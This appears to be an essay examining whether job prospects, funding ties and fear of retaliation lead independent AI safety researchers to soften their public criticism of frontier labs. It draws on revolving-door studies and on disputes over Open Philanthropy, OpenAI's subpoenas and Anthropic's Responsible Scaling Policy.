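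Tabakovic and Wollmann measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. But the patents these examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations than the other patents they granted. Together, the estimates imply that patents granted to future employers, where a job was most at stake, received about 15% to 19% fewer citations than those granted by colleagues. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading much into the 6% to 9% difference between the two groups of examiners.

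The credit analysts who joined companies they had rated may also fit. deHaan and colleagues summarise an early version of the Cornaggia paper as finding that these analysts were tough raters until their last year at the agency.

Examiners who later left had grant rates about 4.5 percentage points higher for all applicants, including firms that never hired them. They may have favored the whole industry they hoped to enter, not just particular firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to draw that conclusion, and the higher citation counts are some evidence that these examiners didn't simply have low standards.

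None of the 336 SEC lawyers in the study joined a law firm they had litigated against. Only four joined a firm that shared a defence with one of those opposing firms, and in three of those cases the two firms worked together only after the lawyer had left the SEC. The study therefore shows how the lawyers treated companies in general, but not whether they did favours for the firms that later hired them.

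The studies also differ in whether the future employer stood to gain from a lenient judgement. The favours appear in the studies where it did, as a rated company, a bank selling securities or a law firm seeking a patent for a client. A company with a poor credit rating, for example, has to pay more to borrow. But a law firm has little reason to resent an SEC lawyer who was hard on another firm's client, and hiring that lawyer gives it a colleague who knows how the agency builds a case. A frontier lab stands to gain from leniency when a nonprofit reviews its safety report, but the SEC lawyers are a better guide to researchers who criticise one lab and hope to work for another.

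### Re-examining the work of people who leave

American law tries to catch such favours afterwards. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires a rating agency to review an analyst's past work when the analyst joins a company they helped to rate, or a bank that arranged a security they helped to rate. The agency must check the ratings the analyst worked on for that employer during roughly the year before leaving, and decide whether a conflict of interest influenced them. If it did, the agency must correct the rating where necessary.

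In 2014, the SEC wrote the details of this procedure, called a "look-back review", into paragraph (c) of Rule 17g-8 (SEC, 2018). Rating agencies must also disclose when analysts move to entities they helped rate. SEC staff regularly examine the agencies, and their report on those examinations covers, among other areas, what happens after employees leave (SEC, 2019).

Lourie's finding of bias in the last year before a move supports a review that concentrates on recent work. But the patent evidence suggests that a review that begins only when somebody changes jobs will miss leniency towards firms that might have hired the person but didn't. At the patent office, that leniency was more than half as large as the leniency towards the actual employer. The agency is also reviewing a rating it issued itself, so it may prefer to find nothing wrong. Kempf's data end before the rule existed and cannot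 show whether it changed how analysts behave.

The rule has an advantage over a ban because it leaves analysts free to take the job. Kempf argues that a broad ban on moving to banks would remove much of the incentive to do accurate work. A ban limited to entities an analyst had recently rated would do less damage, and a look-back review is milder than either ban.

An AI safety nonprofit could adopt something similar with little effort. When a researcher accepts a job at a lab, a colleague with no plans to leave could review the researcher's past year of work on that lab, including drafts, comments on them and dropped projects. If a paragraph accusing the lab's leaders of bad faith was cut a week before publication, the colleague could ask why. There might be a good reason, such as a lack of evidence. Researchers who knew that this review would follow a move to a lab would have an incentive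 to make only changes they could justify.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

Moving to a lab is at least as financially tempting for AI safety researchers as moving to a law firm is for patent examiners. Patent examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000, a gap of at most $85,000. The gap between the typical nonprofit salary in Kidd's figures and the pay that Anthropic has advertised for a research post is about $137,000 or more, before equity. People on higher salaries may care less about each extra dollar. But if a gap of tens of thousands of dollars can affect how examiners treat law firms, a larger one could plausibly affect AI safety researchers too.

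Independent AI researchers also have far fewer possible employers than patent examiners did. Departing examiners could choose among law firms across the United States, and most of the applications they had reviewed came from firms that never hired an examiner. Researchers who study frontier models write about a handful of companies, most of which employ safety researchers, so almost everything they publish concerns a possible employer. If they behave like patent examiners, they should also be somewhat lenient toward labs that never hire them, and most lenient when the labs are recruiting heavily.

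In both fields, the firm can see who made the judgement. The patent office puts the examiner's name on the cover sheet it sends to the law firm, and AI safety researchers sign their papers and blog posts. But when a whole organisation publishes a report, a lab may not know who wrote a harsh sentence or who took one out. Review by colleagues might also limit one person's influence. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervision of junior examiners as mostly a "rubber stamp", so those examiners had a freedom that someone writing a carefully edited nonprofit report may not have.

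Credit rating and AI safety research differ greatly in other ways, including how easily judgments can be measured. Moody's analysts produced about 100 ratings each, all on the same scale, and investors' losses eventually showed which ratings had been too generous. AI safety has no such scale, and a lab's safeguards may look adequate only because they have never faced a serious test.

Even with a common scale, an effect as small as the one in the credit ratings would be hard to find. Suppose somebody scored published criticisms for harshness and compared authors who hoped for a lab job with authors who did not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10% of a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

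**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570**

independent criticisms. Comparing several pieces by the same author would reduce the number, but the whole field may not produce enough criticism of named labs for such a study. A failure to find softening in a few dozen articles would therefore be weak evidence that there is none. An effect of that size would also be too small for a reader to notice in any single article, though it could matter if it pushed a whole field's assessments in the same direction.

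Critics of AI labs also argue their case in public, and other researchers can check a technical argument in ways they can't check a letter grade. This gives some protection against claims that are plainly too kind, but not much against omissions. Patent examiners must also give reasons for their decisions, and stock analysts publish full reports, yet researchers found favouritism in both professions.

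The most serious difference is that critics of AI labs choose their own subjects. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, which makes the comparison between firms convincing. A nonprofit researcher can study a weakness common to all models instead of one company's broken promise, and readers never see that choice. The study by deHaan and colleagues had the same problem, because the SEC does not disclose which companies it investigated but never charged. SEC lawyers who wanted a job elsewhere could have been lenient by dropping cases, and the study would have missed it.

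The study tested indirectly for leniency by looking at cases with heavy press coverage. The SEC could hardly ignore these cases, so any leniency by its lawyers would have had to show in the charges and penalties. SEC lawyers who later became defence lawyers were no softer in these cases than in others. A similar test may be possible in AI safety after a widely reported incident at a lab, when most people who follow the company have a reason to comment and those who say nothing are easier to notice.

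## What people in AI safety say makes them hold back

Tabakovic and Wollmann studied patent examiners' motives using about a million decisions, without having to ask the examiners. Nobody has comparable records for AI safety, so much of the argument rests on what people in the field say about themselves and one another. Admitting to holding back is better evidence than suspecting others of it, but far fewer people admit it.

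### No survey has asked

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether they fear criticising frontier labs, or have ever softened a criticism in the hope of a job. The closest thing is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study in which people in the field described the movement's mistakes. Common answers included supporting the leading AI companies and so feeding a race between them, being too insular, and lacking independent thought. Some participants instead thought the mistake was calling for a pause in AI development. The answers show that some participants would tell an interviewer the movement had been too helpful to the labs, but not whether they had ever kept quiet about a lab. The study also warns that its sample may not represent the field.

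If asked directly, too few people would probably admit to softening their criticism. A list experiment partly solves this problem. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have toned down public criticism of a lab because I might want to work there". If the first half average 2.0 and the second half 2.2, about 20% of respondents have toned down criticism for that reason, and nobody can tell which ones.

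The drawback is low precision. With 200 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the 95% margin of error is about

**1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.20**

or 20 percentage points, so even a true figure of 20% would be hard to tell from zero. MATS has supported only a little over 500 researchers since 2021, and many of them now work at labs, so finding 400 independent respondents would be difficult.

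### Grants from the largest funder

In late 2024, Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, argued on LessWrong that the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was reluctant to do anything to stop the companies that were making human extinction more likely, or to fund anyone who tried. Dickens blamed personal and financial ties to Anthropic, including an investment by Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures was Open Philanthropy's main funder.

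In a statement about a grant to OpenAI, quoted in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to the lab. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, both advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where Daniela is president. Karnofsky married her and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025).

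Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, made the most specific claim about grantees in a reply. He thought that Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, because their relations had already collapsed after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He thought criticising Anthropic was still "slightly risky". In his view, a grantee could safely mix praise with criticism, but it was bad to say that Anthropic was harming the world or should stop. Habryka added that Open Philanthropy had been much more sensitive about such criticism in the past, and that its concern for its reputation did more damage in other areas, for example by making it reluctant to support right-of-centre policy groups.

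If Habryka was right, pressure from a funder would change published criticism in almost the same way as hopes of a job at Anthropic. Researchers would keep their technical objections but leave out their overall judgement of the company. Funder pressure would affect different people, though, since a researcher who would never work at Anthropic might still depend on a grant from that funder.

Habryka had talked with Open Philanthropy's staff for years, but labelled the comment as speculation and named no grantee that had lost money for criticising Anthropic. Lightcone had itself lost funding, which gave Habryka a grievance and also less reason to be tactful. The claim appears in two other places, but Habryka is the source each time. Someone reposted the comment in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, and Habryka made a similar case in a podcast episode,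 *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, which its hosts called "pretty one sided".

Habryka had said that hardly anyone who shaped the field could still get money from Open Philanthropy. A researcher called this "obviously false", since many of those people worked at labs or for governments and no longer needed grants. Another commenter thought that people overestimated how much technical research Open Philanthropy funded. Habryka put its technical grants at about $50m a year and the whole field at about $400m, and said the labs were the main other employers and funders. If those figures are right, the effects of grants and job hopes are hard to separate, because a researcher who loses a grant may have to turn to a lab.

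A third commenter agreed that Open Philanthropy put cultural pressure on people to "stay in line", and that its enthusiasm for model testing and Responsible Scaling Policies came from trusting the labs too much. But the commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy's staff might sincerely be less sure than their critics about how hard the safety problem was. People who think Anthropic may well solve the problem have an honest reason not to fund a campaign against the company.

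Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, gave the funder's side on 14 November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He said that the labs' safety precautions were inadequate and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He said several grantees regularly did so in official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees, but added, "I think this happens too infrequently". A funder can say that and still discourage criticism in practice, but having said it publicly, it would be embarrassed to punish a grantee for criticising a lab.

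Dickens asked for examples, and in January 2025 Muehlhauser posted 32 links that a colleague had collected. He withdrew two after Habryka questioned part of the list. Of the remaining 30, 27 were posts on X from 16 accounts, and one person wrote six of those posts. The list shows that some grantees did criticise labs, but it is weaker support for the claim about official communications, because nearly all of it is individuals' social media posts and Muehlhauser called it a "convenience sample".

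The exchange describes late 2024, and the funding has changed since. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and research on whether AI systems deserve moral concern, which it had previously declined to fund. Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff are becoming a major source of donations. These changes don't show whether telling Anthropic to stop is now more or less risky for a Coefficient grantee.

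### Friends and standing

Dickens cited the economist Bryan Caplan's view that friendships are often a bigger conflict of interest than money. Someone who doesn't want to work at Anthropic may still be reluctant to call a friend's project reckless. This pressure, unlike the hope of being hired, wouldn't end when a researcher took a permanent job elsewhere.

Dickens gave the clearest account of fear in the exchange. Three days after posting, Dickens admitted to having avoided LessWrong because of anxiety that people would be angry. Dickens had thought there was a good chance of being wrong and about a 25% chance that the post would be valuable, and had published it partly because others might agree but be "too afraid of social repercussions". Dickens said the same fear had almost kept this post from being published too. The post criticized a funder rather than a lab, and Dickens did not mention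 a job.

Some people in the discussion thought regular critics suffer for it. One said Habryka and two others were "paying a social cost" for raising concerns, and respected them for it. Another described the work as thankless and suspected it attracts people with an unusual taste for conflict, whom others then dismiss as too combative. That commenter guessed that the general murkiness might delay the spread of an important belief through the community by one to three years. Such a delay softens criticism, because a criticism that everyone accepts two years late may come after the decision it could have changed.

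Some pushback against critics is a response to their mistakes rather than a penalty for honesty. Habryka once gave a 20–25% probability to a conspiracy theory about OpenAI's boardroom crisis that another participant said turned out to be false. Critics who are sometimes wrong should expect people to argue with them, and outsiders can find it hard to tell a social penalty from an ordinary loss of credibility.

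People in Muehlhauser's thread also disagreed about whether manners explain mild language. Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had suggested that people in effective altruism describe the danger of superhuman AI cautiously because of what one can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser replied that the difference had more to do with how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology. A commenter called titotal thought social pressure in effective altruism instead made sceptics pretend to take the danger seriously. David Mathers pointed out that both could be true, if sceptics tone down their views inside the movement and believers tone theirs down outside it. Matthew Barnett, who holds several unpopular views on AI risk, said he had been ignored rather than censored.

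These remarks concern opinions about AI risk rather than opinions about a company. But people with no prospect of a lab job describe similar pressures, which makes it harder to read mild language as a sign of career ambition.

### Fear of retaliation

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy arrived at Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires frontier labs to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the subpoena demanded all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. *OpenAI’s Legal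 Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served him with two subpoenas, the first addressed to Encode and the second to him personally.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a demand similar to Encode's at his home in Oklahoma. Johnston said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Several other small groups that opposed the restructuring also faced subpoenas or complaints from the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

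Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out through the subpoenas whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival lab, was suing the company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, published by The Decoder, reports that Kwon described subpoenas as a standard way to gather information. It also reports that he told critics OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded them. Encode's brief gave OpenAI some reason to ask about Musk, but it doesn't obviously justify asking for private messages about a state law.

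The subpoenas frightened people, whatever OpenAI intended. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life, and Encode's vice president, Sunny Gandhi, told Goldman that it was "terrifying" to have such a large company come after them. Both spoke under their own names, but TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that many of the nonprofit leaders it contacted had asked for anonymity to spare their groups from retaliation. A demand for a list of contacts may also discourage people who never criticise a lab publicly, such as former employees who talk to watchdogs in private.

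Calvin waited from August until October to describe the subpoena in detail. He says he didn't want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill while legislators were still negotiating it, and that he wasn't holding back out of fear. Someone who intends to criticize a lab harshly can therefore delay for tactical reasons. An outsider who saw only the two months of near silence could easily have attributed it to intimidation or career plans.

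The episode also produced the most direct public statement linking criticism of a lab to a career. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, began a public objection to the subpoenas with the words "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". Achiam already had the job that an independent researcher might hope for, and objected despite the possible risk. In *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler suspects that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics.

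Encode and the Midas Project are advocacy groups that don't depend on labs for model access. A nonprofit that tests unreleased models has more to lose from a dispute with a lab, which could punish it without a subpoena by ending their cooperation.

### Donations from Anthropic's staff

In early 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described how watchdogs could become milder without anyone feeling afraid. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees also plan to donate. Much of the money will probably go to AI safety. The writer expected donors to prefer organisations whose work fits their outlook, such as those that test models for Anthropic's safety policy, over groups that want Anthropic to slow down or stop. Only the preferred organisations would grow, even if no donor ever complained about a report.

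Suppose one watchdog is sympathetic to Anthropic, another is hostile, and each has a budget of $10m. If the sympathetic watchdog's budget grows by 30% a year and the hostile one's by 10%, after five years they have about $37m and $16m. The sympathetic watchdog's share of their combined spending rises from 50% to 70%. If the amount each publishes rises with its spending, the average criticism becomes milder even though neither group has changed its opinions. Asking individual researchers whether they soften their criticism would not detect this selection effect among organisations.

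The writer made three predictions for the next five years:

1. Money from Anthropic shares will come to dominate the funding of AI safety nonprofits, with a share above 40%.
2. Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than average.
3. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR obtains substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

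The writer would concede the argument if more than half the funding came from outside the industry and the nonprofits' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The writer had no figure for the current share, so the first prediction lacks a baseline. It could also come true without any softening if the new donors liked harsh critics. The second tests the mechanism more directly, but groups that want binding limits might also grow slowly because they are bad at raising money or their ideas are unpopular. A stronger test would follow the same organisations before and after they first received money from Anthropic's staff, and check whether their statements about Anthropic changed more than those about OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

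The writer acknowledged several things that could weaken the effect. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have started to fund it. Funders might have conflict-of-interest rules that the writer didn't know about. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another, and some may support its critics. The writer answered that, for the effect to hold, donors need only lean the same way on average. Another forum member thought the leaning begins at recruitment, because Anthropic attracts people who already believe in its approach.

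The sums have grown since then. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). In February it had been worth $380 billion. If staff gave AI safety groups shares worth 0.1% of the company at the November valuation, the groups would receive $1.75 billion. That is more than eight times the $205m that Transformer reported Coefficient had given since January 2024 for work on the transition to powerful AI.

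A stock market listing also makes shares easier to sell, though companies often make staff wait some months. Easier sales could weaken the conflict of interest as well as increase donations. A donor who still holds Anthropic shares loses money if a watchdog's report lowers the price, and so does a watchdog that expects future gifts of those shares. Once the donor has sold everything and put the cash in a charitable fund, they no longer have that financial stake, though loyalty to former colleagues may remain. Nonprofits that take this money could therefore ask for several years of funding in cash before they publish anything about the company.

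### How much of this is about jobs

Very little of the testimony concerns independent researchers who hope to work at a lab. The table includes some statements from earlier in the discussion and one from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and said being hired there may affect willingness to speak out.

| Speaker | Speaks about | Reason for holding back | Who might be criticised |
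|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Dickens | Self | Fear of social repercussions | Open Philanthropy |
| Nathan Calvin | Self | Protecting negotiations over a bill | OpenAI |
| Leaders who spoke to TechCrunch | Their own groups | Fear of retaliation | The AI industry and its allies |
| Joshua Achiam | Self | Risk to a current career, though Achiam spoke anyway | OpenAI, Achiam's employer |
| Joe Carlsmith | Self | A job already accepted | Anthropic |
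| Oliver Habryka | Others | Risk to grants | Anthropic |
| Ryan Kidd | Others | Honest beliefs that would look bad | Not specified |
| The forum writer of March 2025 | Others | Hopes of a lab job | Anthropic and other labs |

Three of the eight people mention employment at a lab, but Achiam already worked at one and Carlsmith had accepted a job at one. Only the third, a forum writer, describes outsiders who keep quiet because they want to be hired, and that writer was guessing about other people. No independent researcher among the eight reports softening their own criticism because they wanted a job at a lab.

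That silence counts more against the claim if people who soften their criticism are likely to admit it. Suppose there are 300 independent researchers, 30% of them have softened a criticism because of job hopes, and 2% of those would say so publicly. We would then expect 300 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 1.8 admissions, with about a 16% chance of seeing none, so silence would be fairly strong evidence against softening on that scale. If only 0.5% would admit it, the expected number drops to 0.45 and the chance of seeing none rises to about 64%, which would make silence weak evidence.

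The lower rate seems more realistic. Dickens could admit to anxiety and receive sympathy, and Calvin's reason for waiting reflected well on him. A researcher who admitted to protecting a future job would damage her reputation for independence and might irritate the lab she hoped to join. People who cite fear of a subpoena or a lost grant can blame someone else, so they risk less by mentioning it. The testimony therefore probably understates job hopes compared with the other causes, although nobody can say by how much. People who have given up on getting a lab job could speak more freely, but none of them seems to have described softening a criticism to protect their chances.

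## What independent researchers have said in public about the labs

The last part of the claim, that published criticism is milder because researchers hope for lab jobs, is the easiest to compare with a public record. The strong version, that these hopes keep researchers from criticizing labs harshly, is easy to rule out. Independent researchers, mostly under their own names, have accused named labs of weakening safety rules at the last minute, publishing test reports that don't support their conclusions, and breaking promises. The weaker version, that these hopes soften some criticism, remains plausible, partly because one of the best-known critics has said that he keeps some of his criticism to himself.

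### Greenblatt on Anthropic's security rules

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was applying the ASL-3 protections in its RSP to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model would help amateurs make weapons such as dangerous pathogens. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

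The next day Ryan Greenblatt pointed out on X that Anthropic had loosened the rule on theft eight days before the announcement. Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research and had collaborated with Anthropic. He reposted the criticism on two forums, on one of them in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a running thread he had opened the year before.

Under the old rule, Anthropic's security had to withstand employees who tried to steal the weights. The new rule didn't cover employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt guessed that the exception might cover a high fraction of technical staff, but he couldn't be sure because Anthropic hadn't explained the phrase or said how many people had such access. He also doubted that the company could keep out organised criminals without meeting the old rule, since hackers often get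 in by taking over an insider's access.

Anthropic had argued that theft of the model added little to the danger from amateurs, and that the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job didn't depend on theft. Greenblatt disagreed with both points. He argued that someone might steal the model for another reason, such as its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely. A less careful company could also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. And ASL-3 security would have to last until the next level applied, which he thought might not happen until AI was making research about five times faster.

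Greenblatt's most serious suggestion was that Anthropic might have broken its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company found that it couldn't rule out ASL-3 dangers. If the security already in place met only the new standard, Anthropic would have been out of compliance until it changed the rule. Greenblatt listed ways the company could have complied, such as using temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. But he said outsiders had to take compliance largely on trust.

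This is harsh criticism of one named company by someone who had worked with it and could plausibly have got a job there. Greenblatt also tempered it, saying that he appreciated the new protections, that other companies had worse security commitments, and that a temporary lapse for this particular model didn't seem like a big deal. Habryka had described mixing praise with criticism as the safe way for a grantee to write about Anthropic. But Greenblatt's praise could just as well be sincere, and some of it was unflattering to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he might also have found work.

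At the end of the post he wrote that this sort of criticism was "quite time consuming and costly for me". As a result, he said, there were "specific concerns I have about AI companies which I haven't discussed publicly", and he thought the same was likely true of other people. He did not explain "costly". He may have meant only the time, or also strained relations with people at the labs, but he did not mention jobs.

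Owen Cotton-Barratt, another forum member, partly defended Anthropic, arguing that when nobody understands the risks well in advance, a company may honestly learn near the deadline that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt replied that outsiders can only press for better policies if they see them in time, so a late weakening should count against a company unless the company explains it well. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic to that and suggested a public comment period before any change.

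Nine months later, Karnofsky (2026), who worked at Anthropic, gave a partial answer in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that people at the company had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some believed it should stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he called an unrealistic goal in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought the company probably met. His account supports Greenblatt's suspicion that the old rule was hard to meet, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic was ever out of compliance.

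No public account describes Anthropic penalising Greenblatt. He was still posting about AI policy that summer, and urged people to consider working for groups such as Encode. His employer, Redwood, was financially insecure at the time. Its revenue fell from $10m in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9m, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article based partly on tax filings. The filings don't show why the donations stopped. But Greenblatt, one of Redwood's best-known researchers, criticised Anthropic even though a nonprofit living off its savings has reasons to avoid offending the company's friends among the donors.

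### Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman made criticism of the labs a continuing project. On 30 April 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies were doing on safety. On 17 May he posted Google DeepMind's new safety framework on a forum, and the next day he called it "weak and unambitious" in a headline. Later that month he wrote that AI companies weren't really using external evaluators, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to help hold it to its mission, might be powerless.

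In June 2025 Stein-Perlman published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. An evaluation report describes a lab's tests for dangerous abilities and gives the company's conclusion about whether the model is safe enough to release. He argued that the conclusions mostly don't follow from what the reports contain. This is about as serious as technical criticism of such a report gets, because the reports exist to justify the conclusions. But such criticism would also show a lab his skill, so on its own it is weak evidence of whether he would have held back an attack on anyone's motives.

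His readers seem to have approved. The post about Anthropic's trust had 134 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, more than the post launching the site and the second most of anything he had posted there. Greenblatt's criticism had 68 points. Votes are a poor measure of what a recruiter thinks, and people who disliked the posts may not have voted. But the votes are some evidence that criticising Anthropic doesn't make a person an outcast in this community.

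Stein-Perlman did not go to work at a lab. His profile later described him as researching donation opportunities and listed AI Lab Watch as a previous project. Nothing public suggests that he applied to a lab or that one turned him down. He knew that public acts can affect careers, since he posted *Considerations around career costs of political donations* in October 2025. His case shows that somebody could publicly criticise every leading lab for more than a year and then find other work in the field. Outsiders cannot tell whether he gave up a lab job to do it.

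### The case against Anthropic's leadership

The broadest attack on a single lab was a long forum post in late 2025, whose writer argued that Anthropic could not be trusted unless its governance changed. Like an outside investigator, the writer thanked people who had shared information and asked others to get in touch over the messaging app Signal. The writer also accused named executives of misleading people, whereas Greenblatt and Stein-Perlman had mostly criticised documents.

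Several of the charges concerned promises. The writer said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, led two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, to believe that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later did. The first RSP, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. According to the writer, the company dropped that commitment from later versions without announcing it. The writer also cited Greenblatt's criticism of the change in May 2025.

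The writer also said that Anthropic lobbied to weaken and even to kill SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI developers to have safety plans. Meanwhile, according to the writer, the company gave its staff the impression that it cautiously supported the bill. The writer also accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of making a false claim about a New York bill. Clark had warned of a risk to smaller companies, but the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100m on computing power for a model.

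One writer said that Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047 made some organisations aligned with effective altruism less willing to spend resources supporting the bill. If so, nonprofits followed a lab's lead on a bill meant to restrain it. The writer did not name the organisations, and they could have had reasons other than hopes of employment, such as trust in Anthropic's judgement, worry about their funders or a belief that the bill could not pass without the company's support.

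Some charges rest on published documents that anyone can compare, but for others readers have to trust the writer's account of what unnamed insiders said. The writer also treated Anthropic's better behaviour as image management, which makes it hard to see what the company could have done to earn credit.

Anthropic had already answered a similar charge in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete. A spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company could change its RSP at any time, pointing to a defined process in which the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That description leaves open how the public would learn of a change.

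No public account describes how the post affected its writer's career. The post is weak evidence that someone who wanted to work at Anthropic could safely publish such an attack, because its writer was urging the company's staff to reconsider working there.

### RSP version 3, one event with many reactions

These three critics chose their own subjects and timing. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its RSP, which gave the whole field the same document to respond to.

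Anthropic's old policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of protections, and implied that the company would pause if the protections weren't ready. In the summary of the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Sarah Myers West, a co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, also said in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that the company had pledged to stop building systems it could not control.

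Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped the implied pause. It kept its existing protections but turned stronger ones, such as security against government hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. The old policy already had an escape clause for that situation, but many readers had thought the pause was firm.

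The table lists five reactions from people outside the labs. The comments by Chris Painter of METR appeared in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*, and Habryka's come mostly from the discussion under Karnofsky's post.

| Who | Position in relation to the labs | What they accepted or praised | What they objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, GovAI | Researchers at a policy institute | It is better to be honest than to keep a promise that nobody would follow | Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and still judges its own progress |
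| Chris Painter, METR | METR tests the labs' unreleased models and helped develop the idea of RSPs | Public risk reports and safety goals that outsiders can check | Danger could grow slowly without any single moment that sets off an alarm |
| Oliver Habryka, Lightcone | Runs the forum that hosted much of the debate | The old policy was unworkable, so dropping it was right | Anthropic broke a promise that its staff had used to dismiss critics |
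| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | Chairs a group that grades the labs | Nothing, in a short post on X | Anthropic had asked people to trust its promises and then dropped them |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI | Nothing, in a short post on X | The policy had been empty all along |

Researchers further from the labs seem to criticize them more harshly. Painter's remarks were the mildest. He described the change as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, which spreads the blame well beyond Anthropic. Yudkowsky's remarks were among the harshest. Hopes of a lab job would produce this pattern, but so would dependence on access or selection effects.

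METR also had a stake in the old policy. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of RSPs in 2023, so harshly criticising the failure of RSPs would partly have meant criticising METR. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in the same discussion that the organisation tries to be "boring and neutral and straightforward" and to explain rather than persuade. An organisation with that aim would sound mild about a lab even if none of its staff wanted to work there.

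The form matters as well, since Williams and Freund had several pages to weigh different considerations, while Tegmark's post was a two-line joke. Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction to the policy was "rather negative" and became more positive as they studied it. They described that first reaction openly, which people who want to hide a harsher opinion don't usually do, though a cynic might still call the change softening. They also wrote that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

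Habryka's case shows why a single scale of severity can mislead. He called his dealings with Anthropic about the policy, except those with Karnofsky, "pretty universally terrible", but he agreed with the company that the old policy had to go. He, Williams and Freund were closer on the decision than their language suggests, and differed mainly about how much blame Anthropic deserved for making the promise.

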